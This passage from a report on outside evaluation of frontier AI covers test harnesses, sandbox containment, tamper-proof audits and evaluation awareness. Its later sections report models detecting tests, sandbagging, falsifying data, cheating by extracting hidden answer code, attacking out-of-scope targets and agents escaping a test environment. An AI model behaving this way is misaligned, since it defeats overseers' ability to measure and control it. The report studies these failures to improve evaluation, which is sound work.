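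By default, the bridge also changes the agent. It drops the agent's settings for randomness, maximum output length and reasoning effort, because the developer may have tuned them for a different model. Claude Code makes some background calls to a smaller model, and the bridge sends these to the main model unless the evaluator specifies otherwise. These defaults make sense for testing a new model in an existing harness, but an evaluator testing how well the product works as sold would need to override them.

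Liu, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBeats*, propose that the evaluator should itself be an agent. In this project, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, a test works as follows:

1. A judge agent prepares the environment and sends the task through Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's open standard for passing tasks between agents.
2. The judge offers tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools and data.
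3. The agent under test does the task in whatever way its developer designed.
4. The judge collects the result and calculates the score.

An agent that supports both standards can take any such test without a custom connector. Liu and colleagues tried this in a five-month open competition that attracted 298 judge agents and 467 agents to test. Connecting every possible pair individually would have taken 139,166 connectors, whereas using the standards took 765 implementations, one for each agent. Most of those pairs would not be needed, since a coding agent doesn't have to be tested on customer service, but the competition is good evidence that independent developers can build to the standards. A separate study of coding agents produced results consistent with published ones.

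In such tests, the agent can keep its own harness, which removes one difference from normal use. But a customer's tools, data and requests may still differ from the judge's, so AgentBeats' documentation goes too far in claiming that the tests directly reflect performance in production. If the judge uses a language model to grade answers, someone also has to check the grading.

Other designs test only the model and supply the rest of the agent. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) converts each benchmark into instructions, tools and an environment, then runs every model in the same harness. The table compares what the four designs require and what they let the evaluator record.

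| Design | What the developer must provide | What the evaluator can record |
|---|---|---|
| HAL | A Python function that runs the agent | Model calls, costs and execution logs |
| Inspect's sandbox bridge | An agent that the evaluator can install and redirect | Model calls, and the tools that Inspect runs |
| AgentBeats | An agent that supports A2A and MCP | Messages, results and calls to the judge's tools |
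| UniACE | Access to a model | Every tool call and the final state of the environment |

AgentBeats works best for a developer who wants to keep the agent's design private, because the agent can remain on the developer's servers. The evaluator then sees less of what the agent does, and calls to the agent's own tools don't pass through the judge. Inspect has a similar gap, since its only information about tools that the agent runs itself comes from what the agent reports in its model requests.

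Some products meet none of these requirements. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for scientific agents, has a category for agents that have no public code and no API, only a website or app. An evaluator would have to operate such an agent by hand or write software that clicks through its screens.

### Is the test about the model or the whole agent?

An evaluator can compare models by running them in a shared harness, and complete agents by connecting to them through a shared protocol such as A2A. *MASEval* (2026) treats the whole agent as the thing to test, on the grounds that any assumption about its internals would exclude some designs. *AgentCompass* (2026) specifies the benchmark, harness, environment and model separately, so an evaluator can change one and keep the others fixed. If a score rises when only the model changes, the model is the likely reason, but if the harness changed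 too, the evaluator can't tell which one helped.

Zhu and colleagues show how much can depend on the harness. They ran 15 models on seven benchmarks, more than 400,000 runs in total, and compared some of the scores with those published for the original harnesses. On a test of customer service for an online shop, the ranking of two older OpenAI models reversed:

| Model | Original harness | Shared harness |
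|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote short tool calls that the new harness could run directly, while GPT-4o's longer outputs caused delays and formatting errors. The harness may not explain the whole reversal, because the original scores came from earlier work and the hosted models may have changed since. The stopping rule is also unclear, because the paper sets a limit of 20 steps per agent but reports an average of 34.6 on one group of tasks.

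Across the benchmarks, some scores went up and others went down, so an evaluator cannot correct for a new harness by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Anyone who adapts an existing benchmark to a shared protocol should therefore run a few of the same agents on both versions before comparing new scores with old ones.

### How did GPT-6 Astra score both 62.7% and 99.9%?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, turn-based games without instructions. An agent must work out each game's rules and goal, and its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

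With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, four of which appear here with the cost of each test rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

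| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because at all six levels of reasoning effort the model scored at least 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and at most 62.7% with the Standard harness. The harness also affects what an evaluator would conclude about reasoning effort, because changing the effort moved the score by up to 45 percentage points with the Standard harness but only about three with the Provider Adapter.

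OpenAI had described the likely cause in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and compacted the conversation instead of deleting old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI ran this test itself and benefits from the higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion.

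ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every provider's model the same minimal interface, which makes scores comparable. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings its customers use, since it trains its models to work with them. Both arguments are reasonable. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter score for showing what Astra can do.

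For a dangerous capability, an evaluator should give more weight to the native harness. Someone who used only the Standard harness would have underestimated Astra by 37 percentage points. A low score in a common harness cannot show that a system lacks an ability, because its developer or a customer may have a better harness.

A common interface can also favour some models over others. The Standard harness suits a model that writes good notes and penalises one that relies on its earlier reasoning. With the native harness, ARC Prize cannot read the hidden reasoning that the model carries from one request to the next, which is a drawback for an independent evaluator. Some common frameworks also won't accept a native setup unchanged. For instance, Inspect's bridge rejects requests that refer to a conversation stored on OpenAI's servers, so the agent has to send the whole conversation each time.

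The most misleading comparison, made in many reports, sets Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from the other one. The technology news site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize now plans to publish both types of score, clearly labelled.

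### Tools and network access are also a way out

An agent with a web browser and a command line can affect systems outside the test. In 2026, agents under test at more than one company reached real outside systems, in several cases because the test environment was misconfigured. An interface for testing agents therefore has to let the evaluator set limits on what the agent can reach that hold even if the agent tries to get around them.

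After an incident that affected the AI hosting company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. This result from the developer's own test is encouraging, but containment is still necessary. By the rule of three, even 100 cases without a violation would be compatible with a true violation rate of 3%.

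Blocking all outside access is the simplest solution, but it rules out many realistic tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that some existing sandboxes could run Python code securely but gave agents no access to the internet or file systems. It therefore built its own sandboxing tools for Inspect, and evaluators can choose between them depending on the test.

A sandbox controls only what runs inside it. Some tools, such as a model provider's built-in web search, run on the provider's servers, so an agent could use them to reach the internet even if its sandbox has no network connection. Inspect's sandbox bridge withholds such tools unless the evaluator allows them. It logs a warning when it withholds one, because otherwise the evaluator could not tell whether the tool was missing or the model chose not to use it. For models that might try to bypass controls, the institute recommends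 blocking network access, or limiting it to the addresses the task needs, and considering stronger isolation such as a virtual machine.

Some tests can use saved copies of web pages instead of live access. Zhu and colleagues offer this option, which makes the test easier to repeat because the pages stay the same. But models scored quite differently on saved and live versions of the same tasks, so results from saved pages may not apply to the live web.

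Containment is harder when the agent runs on its developer's servers, as AgentBeats allows. The judge can limit the tools it offers but not what else the agent can reach. The evaluator would have to rely on the developer's containment or ask for a copy to run in a sandbox.

A shared protocol can leave fewer places for configuration mistakes, with 35 adapters to check instead of 300 connectors, but a mistake in a shared component could affect every test that uses it. Before each series of tests and after any change to the environment, the evaluator can run an ordinary program in place of the agent to confirm that the program cannot reach addresses outside the permitted list.

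## When can what comes through the interface be trusted?

In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling cars that could recognise an emissions test. According to the agency's notice of violation, quoted in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025), software in the cars monitored the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These inputs precisely tracked the official test procedure. When they did not match a test, the software made the emission controls perform worse. The emissions measured in the test were therefore real but lower than on the road.

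Capability models and failure rates can both mislead if a system responds differently to evaluators than to everyone else. The developer of a hosted model could arrange this more easily than Volkswagen did. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers usually know when tests take place and keep control of the system, so they could give evaluators one version and customers another. Developers may also have a motive, since a change that makes a system more useful to customers can make it do worse in an audit. None of this is evidence that any developer has done so.

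### Why one explanation cannot expose a lie

A developer could also show evaluators the system's real decisions but give false reasons for them. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare this to a nightclub bouncer who rejects people because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. A guest who hears one such explanation cannot refute it, because he is wearing those shoes and was rejected. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that the same is true of any program that sorts people into two classes. For any single decision, some rule based only on permitted features gives the same result, so the developer can present that rule as the reason.

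Two decisions can be enough to expose a provider that falsely claims to use only permitted features. If two applicants have the same permitted features but receive different decisions, the provider must have used a forbidden one. To see how hard such pairs are to find, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks to judge credit risk from a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers. They then replaced some customers' values for four features (age, employment, sex-and-status, and foreigner status) with those of other customers. Changing all four features reversed 4.25% of the decisions. Changing only the sex-and-status feature reversed 0.27%.

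A user would need between 107 and 1,704 pairs to be 99% confident of catching such a provider. Le Merrer and Trédan give a range of 160 to 2,555, but those figures correspond to 99.9% confidence. A regulator could test this many pairs, but a customer who applies for one loan could not. The provider could also block the test by limiting how many requests each user may send. The interface therefore has to let the evaluator submit many invented profiles. The evaluator can then find the pairs from the decisions, without having to believe any explanation.

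### Audits that stay accurate afterwards

An honest answer can also stop being representative after the audit. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) study an auditor who wants to measure the difference between two groups' approval rates. The following example adapts one of theirs.

A lender approves everyone in group A and all 800 applicants in group B, so the true gap in approval rates is zero. The auditor picks 400 members of group B at random and asks for the lender's decision on each. A sample of this size normally gives the approval rate to within about five percentage points. All 400 answers are "approved", and the auditor correctly reports no gap. The lender then changes its model to reject the other 400 applicants in group B. The gap is now 50 percentage points, but every answer in the auditor's records is still correct.

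Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate remains accurate for every model that the lender could switch to without contradicting its recorded answers. If *H* is the set of models the lender might use, *S* the set of queries, *μ*(*h*) the gap under model *h* and *m* the auditor's estimate, the condition is

|*μ*(*h*) − *m*| ≤ *ε* for every *h* in *H* that gives the recorded answers on *S*.

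The number of queries needed depends heavily on *H*. Suppose the auditor wants the estimate to be within five percentage points. If the lender can use any rule, each applicant outside the audit could get either decision. The auditor can then leave out at most 80 of the 800, so that the possible gaps span no more than ten points and the midpoint is within five points of all of them. This takes 720 queries. But if the lender can only set a minimum credit score for group B, and all the scores are different, four queries are enough. The auditor asks about the applicant with the middle score, and the answer settles the decision for half of the group. After three more such queries, the decision is uncertain for only 50 applicants.

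The best deterministic strategy follows the same idea. At each step, the auditor chooses the query whose less helpful answer leaves the least work. Yan and Zhang prove that no other deterministic strategy has a better worst case. Computing this strategy is infeasible for large sets of models, but they also give a randomised one that needs nearly as few queries and much less computation.

To need fewer queries, the auditor must know what kind of model the lender uses, which partly means knowing its design. A large neural network is probably closer to "any rule" than to a minimum score. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) also notes that in practice an auditor would agree with the platform beforehand on a limited number of queries. An auditor limited to 400 queries could estimate the current gap but could not obtain the guarantee if the lender's model could follow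 any rule.

The guarantee also assumes that the lender keeps giving the recorded answers. Someone has to check this by repeating the queries, and the check is useful only if the lender cannot tell that the queries come from an auditor.

### Testing as an ordinary customer

An evaluator can send the same test items through their official access and through an account that looks like any other customer's, then use Gao and colleagues' test to check whether the two sets of responses differ. The comparison has to use the real test items, because a provider might switch versions based on what a prompt asks rather than who sends it.

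Customer accounts offer a smaller interface, usually without access to a model's raw reasoning or to a version without safeguards. The provider may also limit or ban an account whose requests look like preparations for a cyberattack. The evaluator has to run the comparison after release, because before then there are no customers to blend in with.

### Who gets to see the test?

Evaluators have to keep test items secret so that developers cannot train on them, but a developer can record any items sent through its API. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify it. The creators of the ARC-AGI benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept their fully private set away from the API. Test items on subjects such as cybersecurity may also contain information that would be dangerous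 if it leaked.

Evaluators may need to keep their scoring method secret too. If a developer knows that an evaluator will measure only how many dangerous messages a filter catches, it can make the filter block almost everything.

Developers may want to monitor evaluators to check that they stay within the agreed limits and handle confidential information securely, but monitoring can reveal the test to the developer. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs information that the other wants to hide. They find that most proposed solutions protect only the developer. One requires the developer to read and approve all the audit code. A neutral intermediary who sees both sides' secrets could help, but the developer would have to give up some control. Evaluators currently have little power to insist on such an arrangement because they depend on voluntary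 agreements.

Keeping an evaluator's methods secret from the developer can also make an evaluation worse. After an early audit by the organisation now called METR, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped it find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead give evaluators more access to the model and more information about it. Evaluators might then spend time rediscovering things the developer already knew, but Bucknall and colleagues think this may be worthwhile to keep the evaluation independent.

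An evaluator who cannot stop the developer from logging test items can hold back half of them. If a later version of the model improves much more on the exposed half, the developer may have trained on it.

### Proving which model took the test

An enclave is a protected region of a computer that encrypts its memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. Remote attestation lets outsiders check what software the enclave is running. The hardware calculates a hash of the loaded software, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes, and signs it with a secret key. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes using enclaves to make AI-assisted grant decisions auditable. It cautions that the evidence depends on how well the manufacturer built the enclave, whether the list of approved fingerprints is up to date, and how far people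 trust the manufacturer's attestation system.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that protects both sides' secrets:

1. The developer and the auditor check the enclave's attestation, then send it the encrypted model and the encrypted test.
2. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall result.
3. It publishes a signed record that links the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.
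4. When a customer later uses the model in an enclave, each reply comes with a signed record showing that it came from the audited model.

The auditor never receives the weights, and the developer never sees the test items. Each customer session also starts with empty memory.

Schnabl and colleagues tested this on Amazon's enclaves with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

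| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| No enclave, four processor cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of ordinary cores and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares ordinary cores with the GPU. An agent run producing a million tokens would take more than six days in the enclave and less than an hour and a half on the GPU. Compression may also affect the result, since the enclave's model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. Schnabl and colleagues expected that newer GPUs with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times, but had not built such a version.

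Alternatively, a zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a particular model produced an output, without revealing the model's weights. According to Schnabl and colleagues, this is orders of magnitude slower. Bucknall and colleagues say the proposals they reviewed assume that the developer sees the whole audit, so these proofs would not keep the test items secret from the developer.

An enclave can rule out a substituted model, but it cannot show that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Attestation would not have caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating, for example, because the cars ran the same software during the test as on the road, so the hashes would have matched.

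### When the model suspects a test

Language models can recognise signs of a test even if nobody programmed them to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness and usually measure it by searching a model's reasoning text for remarks about being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), of the safety evaluator Apollo Research, reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for files with names such as "grader.py". Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed evaluation awareness and decreased when they induced it, which suggests that ordinary tests can make a model look safer than it is.

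Test results can also understate a model's abilities. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research found that GPT-5 sometimes deliberately underperformed to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal.

Newer measurements are higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo's six test environments and from OpenAI's simulation of ordinary coding work.

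| Model | Setting | Runs with stated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, extra-high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, extra-high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work | 9.6% |

In one of Apollo's environments, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often suspected it was being tested and the evaluation lasted only three days. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning text, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5.

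The simulation shows how more realistic queries can help. OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks from its staff's use of its coding agent, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a replacement using simulated tools. A judge model mistook Astra's version for the original 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's advantage was slightly larger when OpenAI left out the tasks where either model mentioned a test, so stated awareness of being tested does not explain it. An outside evaluator would struggle to repeat this, because the conversations belong to the developer and its users and may be confidential.

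### What if the model does not mention its suspicion?

An evaluator can discard runs in which a model writes that it may be in a test, but not runs in which it suspects this without writing it down. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the runs in which it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If it states a suspicion in 41% of runs and suspects nothing in the rest, discarding that 41% gives the correct rate of 1%. If it also has an unstated suspicion in another 50% of runs, the 59% of runs that are kept give a rate of about 0.15%.

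Anthropic has looked in its models' activations for signs that they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports such signs in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests. In a breakdown by turn, 6.5% of turns showed awareness only in the activations, 0.8% only in the text and 0.3% in both, so an evaluator who read only the text would have missed about 86% of the turns that showed awareness. A further 9.4% were ambiguous, so the internal evidence is uncertain too. Anthropic described awareness in the later Mythos 5 as significant and not always verbalised, and found much more stated awareness in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

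How much this affects behaviour is less clear. Anthropic judged the effects on Claude Opus 4.8 to be modest. When it suppressed the internal signals of awareness in Opus 4.6, the model became somewhat more willing to help with misuse, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*. Real use might therefore be less safe than the tests suggested. However, checking whether a request is a test may be one way the model recognises misuse, and it would then do the same with real users.

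A model that recognises a test does not always behave better. OpenAI notes that a model can correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that it will be rewarded for following dangerous instructions. A model may also be careless because it thinks nothing is real. In simulated cybersecurity challenges run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes this, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated, before acting, that parts of their environment were simulated.

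Reasoning text is the easiest evidence to obtain of whether a model believes it is being tested, but Astra's is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and OpenAI found that Astra is also better at controlling what it writes there. Training a model not to mention tests would lower its measured test awareness without necessarily changing its ability to detect them. Evaluators therefore also need to know whether the developer has trained against the reasoning text. If it has, or if the text is no longer informative, they may need access to the model's activations, which carries security risks.

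### Was the task really solved?

A record of passes and failures can mislead even if the model behaves the same way in tests as in other work, because the model may pass by cheating. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

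The result depends on how the evaluator scores runs in which the agent cheats. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. The table shows three ways to score this example, along with METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Cheating counts as | Score in the example | METR's time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 3 of 10 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
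| No attempt | 3 of 6 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | 7 of 10 | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If the agent had been unable to cheat, it would have solved between three and seven of the tasks, assuming the other six runs went the same way. Counting cheating as failure therefore probably understates its ability, and counting it as success probably overstates it. Leaving out the runs with cheating does not solve the problem, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. When METR left out such runs, it had no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

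METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on long-term trends and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Relying on OpenAI's scores makes this judgment less independent.

An evaluator who sees only whether each task passed its automatic check would count seven successes in the example. They need transcripts of the agent's actions to tell the four cheats from the three proper solutions, and someone has to read those transcripts or check the judgements of a program that reads them. OpenAI also gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning. Actions alone may be enough to reveal a stolen answer, but OpenAI notes that evaluators often cannot use them to tell deliberate underperformance from an honest mistake.

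Transcripts show which runs to distrust, but not what the agent could have done without cheating. The evaluator has to fix the loophole and rerun the task to find that out, which can be expensive for tasks that take a skilled person days. Clearer instructions may also reduce cheating, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

Readers of METR's findings also have to trust OpenAI's review of them. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR states that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

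## What access do evaluators get in practice?

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) use the same public service as any customer. Developers give a few organisations early access, but rarely more than a few weeks before launch. At the start of 2026, evaluators rarely or never saw a model's training data, its internals or even basic documentation about how the developer had trained and deployed it. OpenAI gave METR more access than most evaluators get by letting it read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning.

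Brundage and colleagues propose, as a minimum, timely black-box access through an API, preferably with settings the evaluator can change, such as the temperature and the amount of reasoning. Timing matters because a result that arrives after release cannot affect the decision to release. The settings matter because they can greatly change the result. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, changing the reasoning effort moved the score by up to 45 percentage points with one harness.

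With this minimum, an evaluator can confirm that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out. When a model refuses a request, the evaluator often can't tell whether it was able to do what was asked. To find out, the evaluator needs a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests.

### What can go wrong with a simple API

Brundage and colleagues list practical obstacles that can spoil even a black-box test, including "crushingly low" rate limits. Suppose a developer allows 1,000 requests a day and each run of an agent takes 100 requests. In 20 days, an evaluator can complete 200 runs. If none fail, the evaluator can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 1.5%, by the rule of three. With five days of testing, that upper bound rises to about 6%. Lowering it to 0.1% in 20 days would require 15,000 requests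 a day.

Technical faults use up some of the time evaluators get. Some API bugs appear only after hours of testing, and servers that run very large, slow models may time out before the model finishes. A developer may also introduce a new reasoning setting without warning and break test software that worked the day before.

The evaluator may not know which model is answering. Developers sometimes update a model during an evaluation, and some providers switch to a weaker or compressed model when their servers are overloaded, without telling anyone. If the model changes after 100 of the 200 runs, the evaluator has only 100 runs of each version, enough to show at best that each version's failure rate is below about 3%. The change-detection tests described earlier could catch some of these switches if the rate limit leaves room for the extra requests.

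Some claims are better tested from ordinary accounts than from special evaluator accounts. For example, a developer might claim to detect customers who split a cyberattack into harmless-looking requests and spread them over several accounts. Brundage and colleagues point out that special treatment would undermine a test of such defences. The evaluators may have to break the terms of use to run the test, so they need a promise of legal protection more than a higher rate limit.

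### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which model developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give external evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code recognises best practice, the state of the art and "more innovative" processes as appropriate, but it does not specify which kinds of access fall under each. The matching is therefore the researchers' interpretation, which they expect to revise as practices change.

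Access Level 1 (AL1) corresponds to best practice, and Charnock and colleagues consider it the minimum under the Code. The evaluator can query the model before release, read its raw reasoning, switch its safety filters on and off, and test a helpful-only version as well as versions saved during training. The developer supplies the system prompt, a list of the potentially dangerous topics in the training data, and details of how the safety filters work and perform. The evaluation lasts at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, because evaluators at this level will probably find only obvious vulnerabilities.

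AL2 corresponds to the state of the art. It adds token probabilities, control over how the model samples its words, the safety filters' response to each prompt, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. The developer also describes its internal tests in detail. AL2 might suit models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones. Charnock and colleagues think developers could clearly offer it today, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with any that remain. Developers have granted fine-tuning, sampling controls and token probabilities on various occasions, but those precedents do not show that any one evaluator has had everything in AL2 at once.

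AL3 adds access to activations and gradients, and fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator defines. The developer hands over its full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data, and the evaluation lasts more than 20 business days. AL3 would suit a model whose release depends on the result. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

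Evaluations often fall short of AL1. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Apollo's later evaluation of GPT-6 Astra lasted three days. AL1's 20-day figure comes from the Code, so short evaluations do not lower it. But Charnock and colleagues partly base the rest of AL1 on what developers already do, so those requirements could weaken if developers start giving evaluators less access.

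Brundage and colleagues instead grade how far people can rely on an audit's conclusions, using four AI Assurance Levels:

- At the first level, an auditor spends a few weeks with API access and can report finding no sign of a particular dangerous ability. The auditor takes most of the developer's statements on trust.
- The second level takes months and includes grey-box access and staff interviews. The auditor can repeat some of the developer's own tests and check that the released model is the one they audited.
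- The third level involves white-box access and several years of monitoring, which should expose most attempts at concealment.
- At the fourth level, auditors could detect deliberate deception even by a developer that exploits every chance to cheat.

They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The other two are not yet feasible.

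### Why developers hold back

Developers worry most about leaks. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that people can use even an API to copy a model's abilities, extract its training data or find ways around its safeguards. Deeper access adds to the danger because an evaluator who fine-tunes a model or studies its filters learns how to defeat its safeguards, and the evaluator's notes would be useful to an attacker. Evaluators who work for several developers might also accidentally reveal one company's methods to another.

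Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues suggest in *Auditing AI* that capping an auditor's queries may be appropriate, because in theory anyone with unlimited queries could reconstruct a model. A cap gives little protection to a model already on sale, since a competitor can buy queries like any other customer. It makes more sense for information that customers never see. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends limiting both time and queries for such material, and cites Apollo's rate-limited access to the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini as a precedent. With limits like these, an evaluator can still read examples of a model's reasoning but will find it hard to estimate how often a rare pattern occurs.

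Evaluations also take up staff time, because employees have to supervise the evaluators and run the security measures. A long evaluation can delay a release, and if the developer keeps changing the model during a 20-day evaluation, the version tested may differ from the one it eventually sells. Developers may also fear that evaluators will uncover something embarrassing or illegal, which is an understandable reason to refuse access, but that possibility is also why everyone else should want evaluators to have more.

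Evaluators argue that better access makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability. It also benefits the developer, they say, because evaluators with time to rerun a faulty test are less likely to exaggerate an ability. Access to internal results lets evaluators check the developer's claims. In one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. METR could have verified that itself if it had seen the full reports.

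Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and existing safeguards can probably manage the risk. Developers can give evaluators temporary accounts that close automatically, restrict each person to the information they need, and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. For white-box tests, evaluators can send their analyses to the developer's servers or use secure enclaves. A standard contract and a dedicated contact person would save both sides time. Their argument relies largely on experience in other industries, and they concede that some developers may lack the staff to implement the safeguards.

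### Can more queries make up for less access?

Charnock and colleagues doubt that one form of access can replace another, so more queries may not make up for a developer's refusal to share a model's internals. Full documentation, for example, would not make a backdoor easy to find without white-box access.

Goyal and colleagues measured such trade-offs by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of the target model each network could see, how many queries it received, and how many parameters it had, which they used as a measure of computing power. They tried this on three tasks:

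| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger auditor |
| Detect when a developer reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to hidden layers, especially early ones |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one hidden layer |

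An auditor measuring group differences might therefore accept extra queries in place of access to the model's internals, while one looking for manipulated responses should be more reluctant to do so. More access did not always help auditors detect kinds of lies they had not seen in training, but using a larger auditor did. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny compared with a commercial language model. The auditors also learned from examples with known answers, which a real evaluator may not have. The method is more useful than the specific trade-offs it found between queries and internal access, because a developer and an evaluator could repeat it on an open model before they negotiate.

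### From an API to a desk in the developer's office

Evaluators cannot tell through an API whether a developer keeps its own AI agents under control. Developers use unreleased models in their research, and whether they would stop an agent running on one of these models from attacking another company depends on internal logs, alerts and the people who respond to them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes giving evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while they work in its offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

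In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

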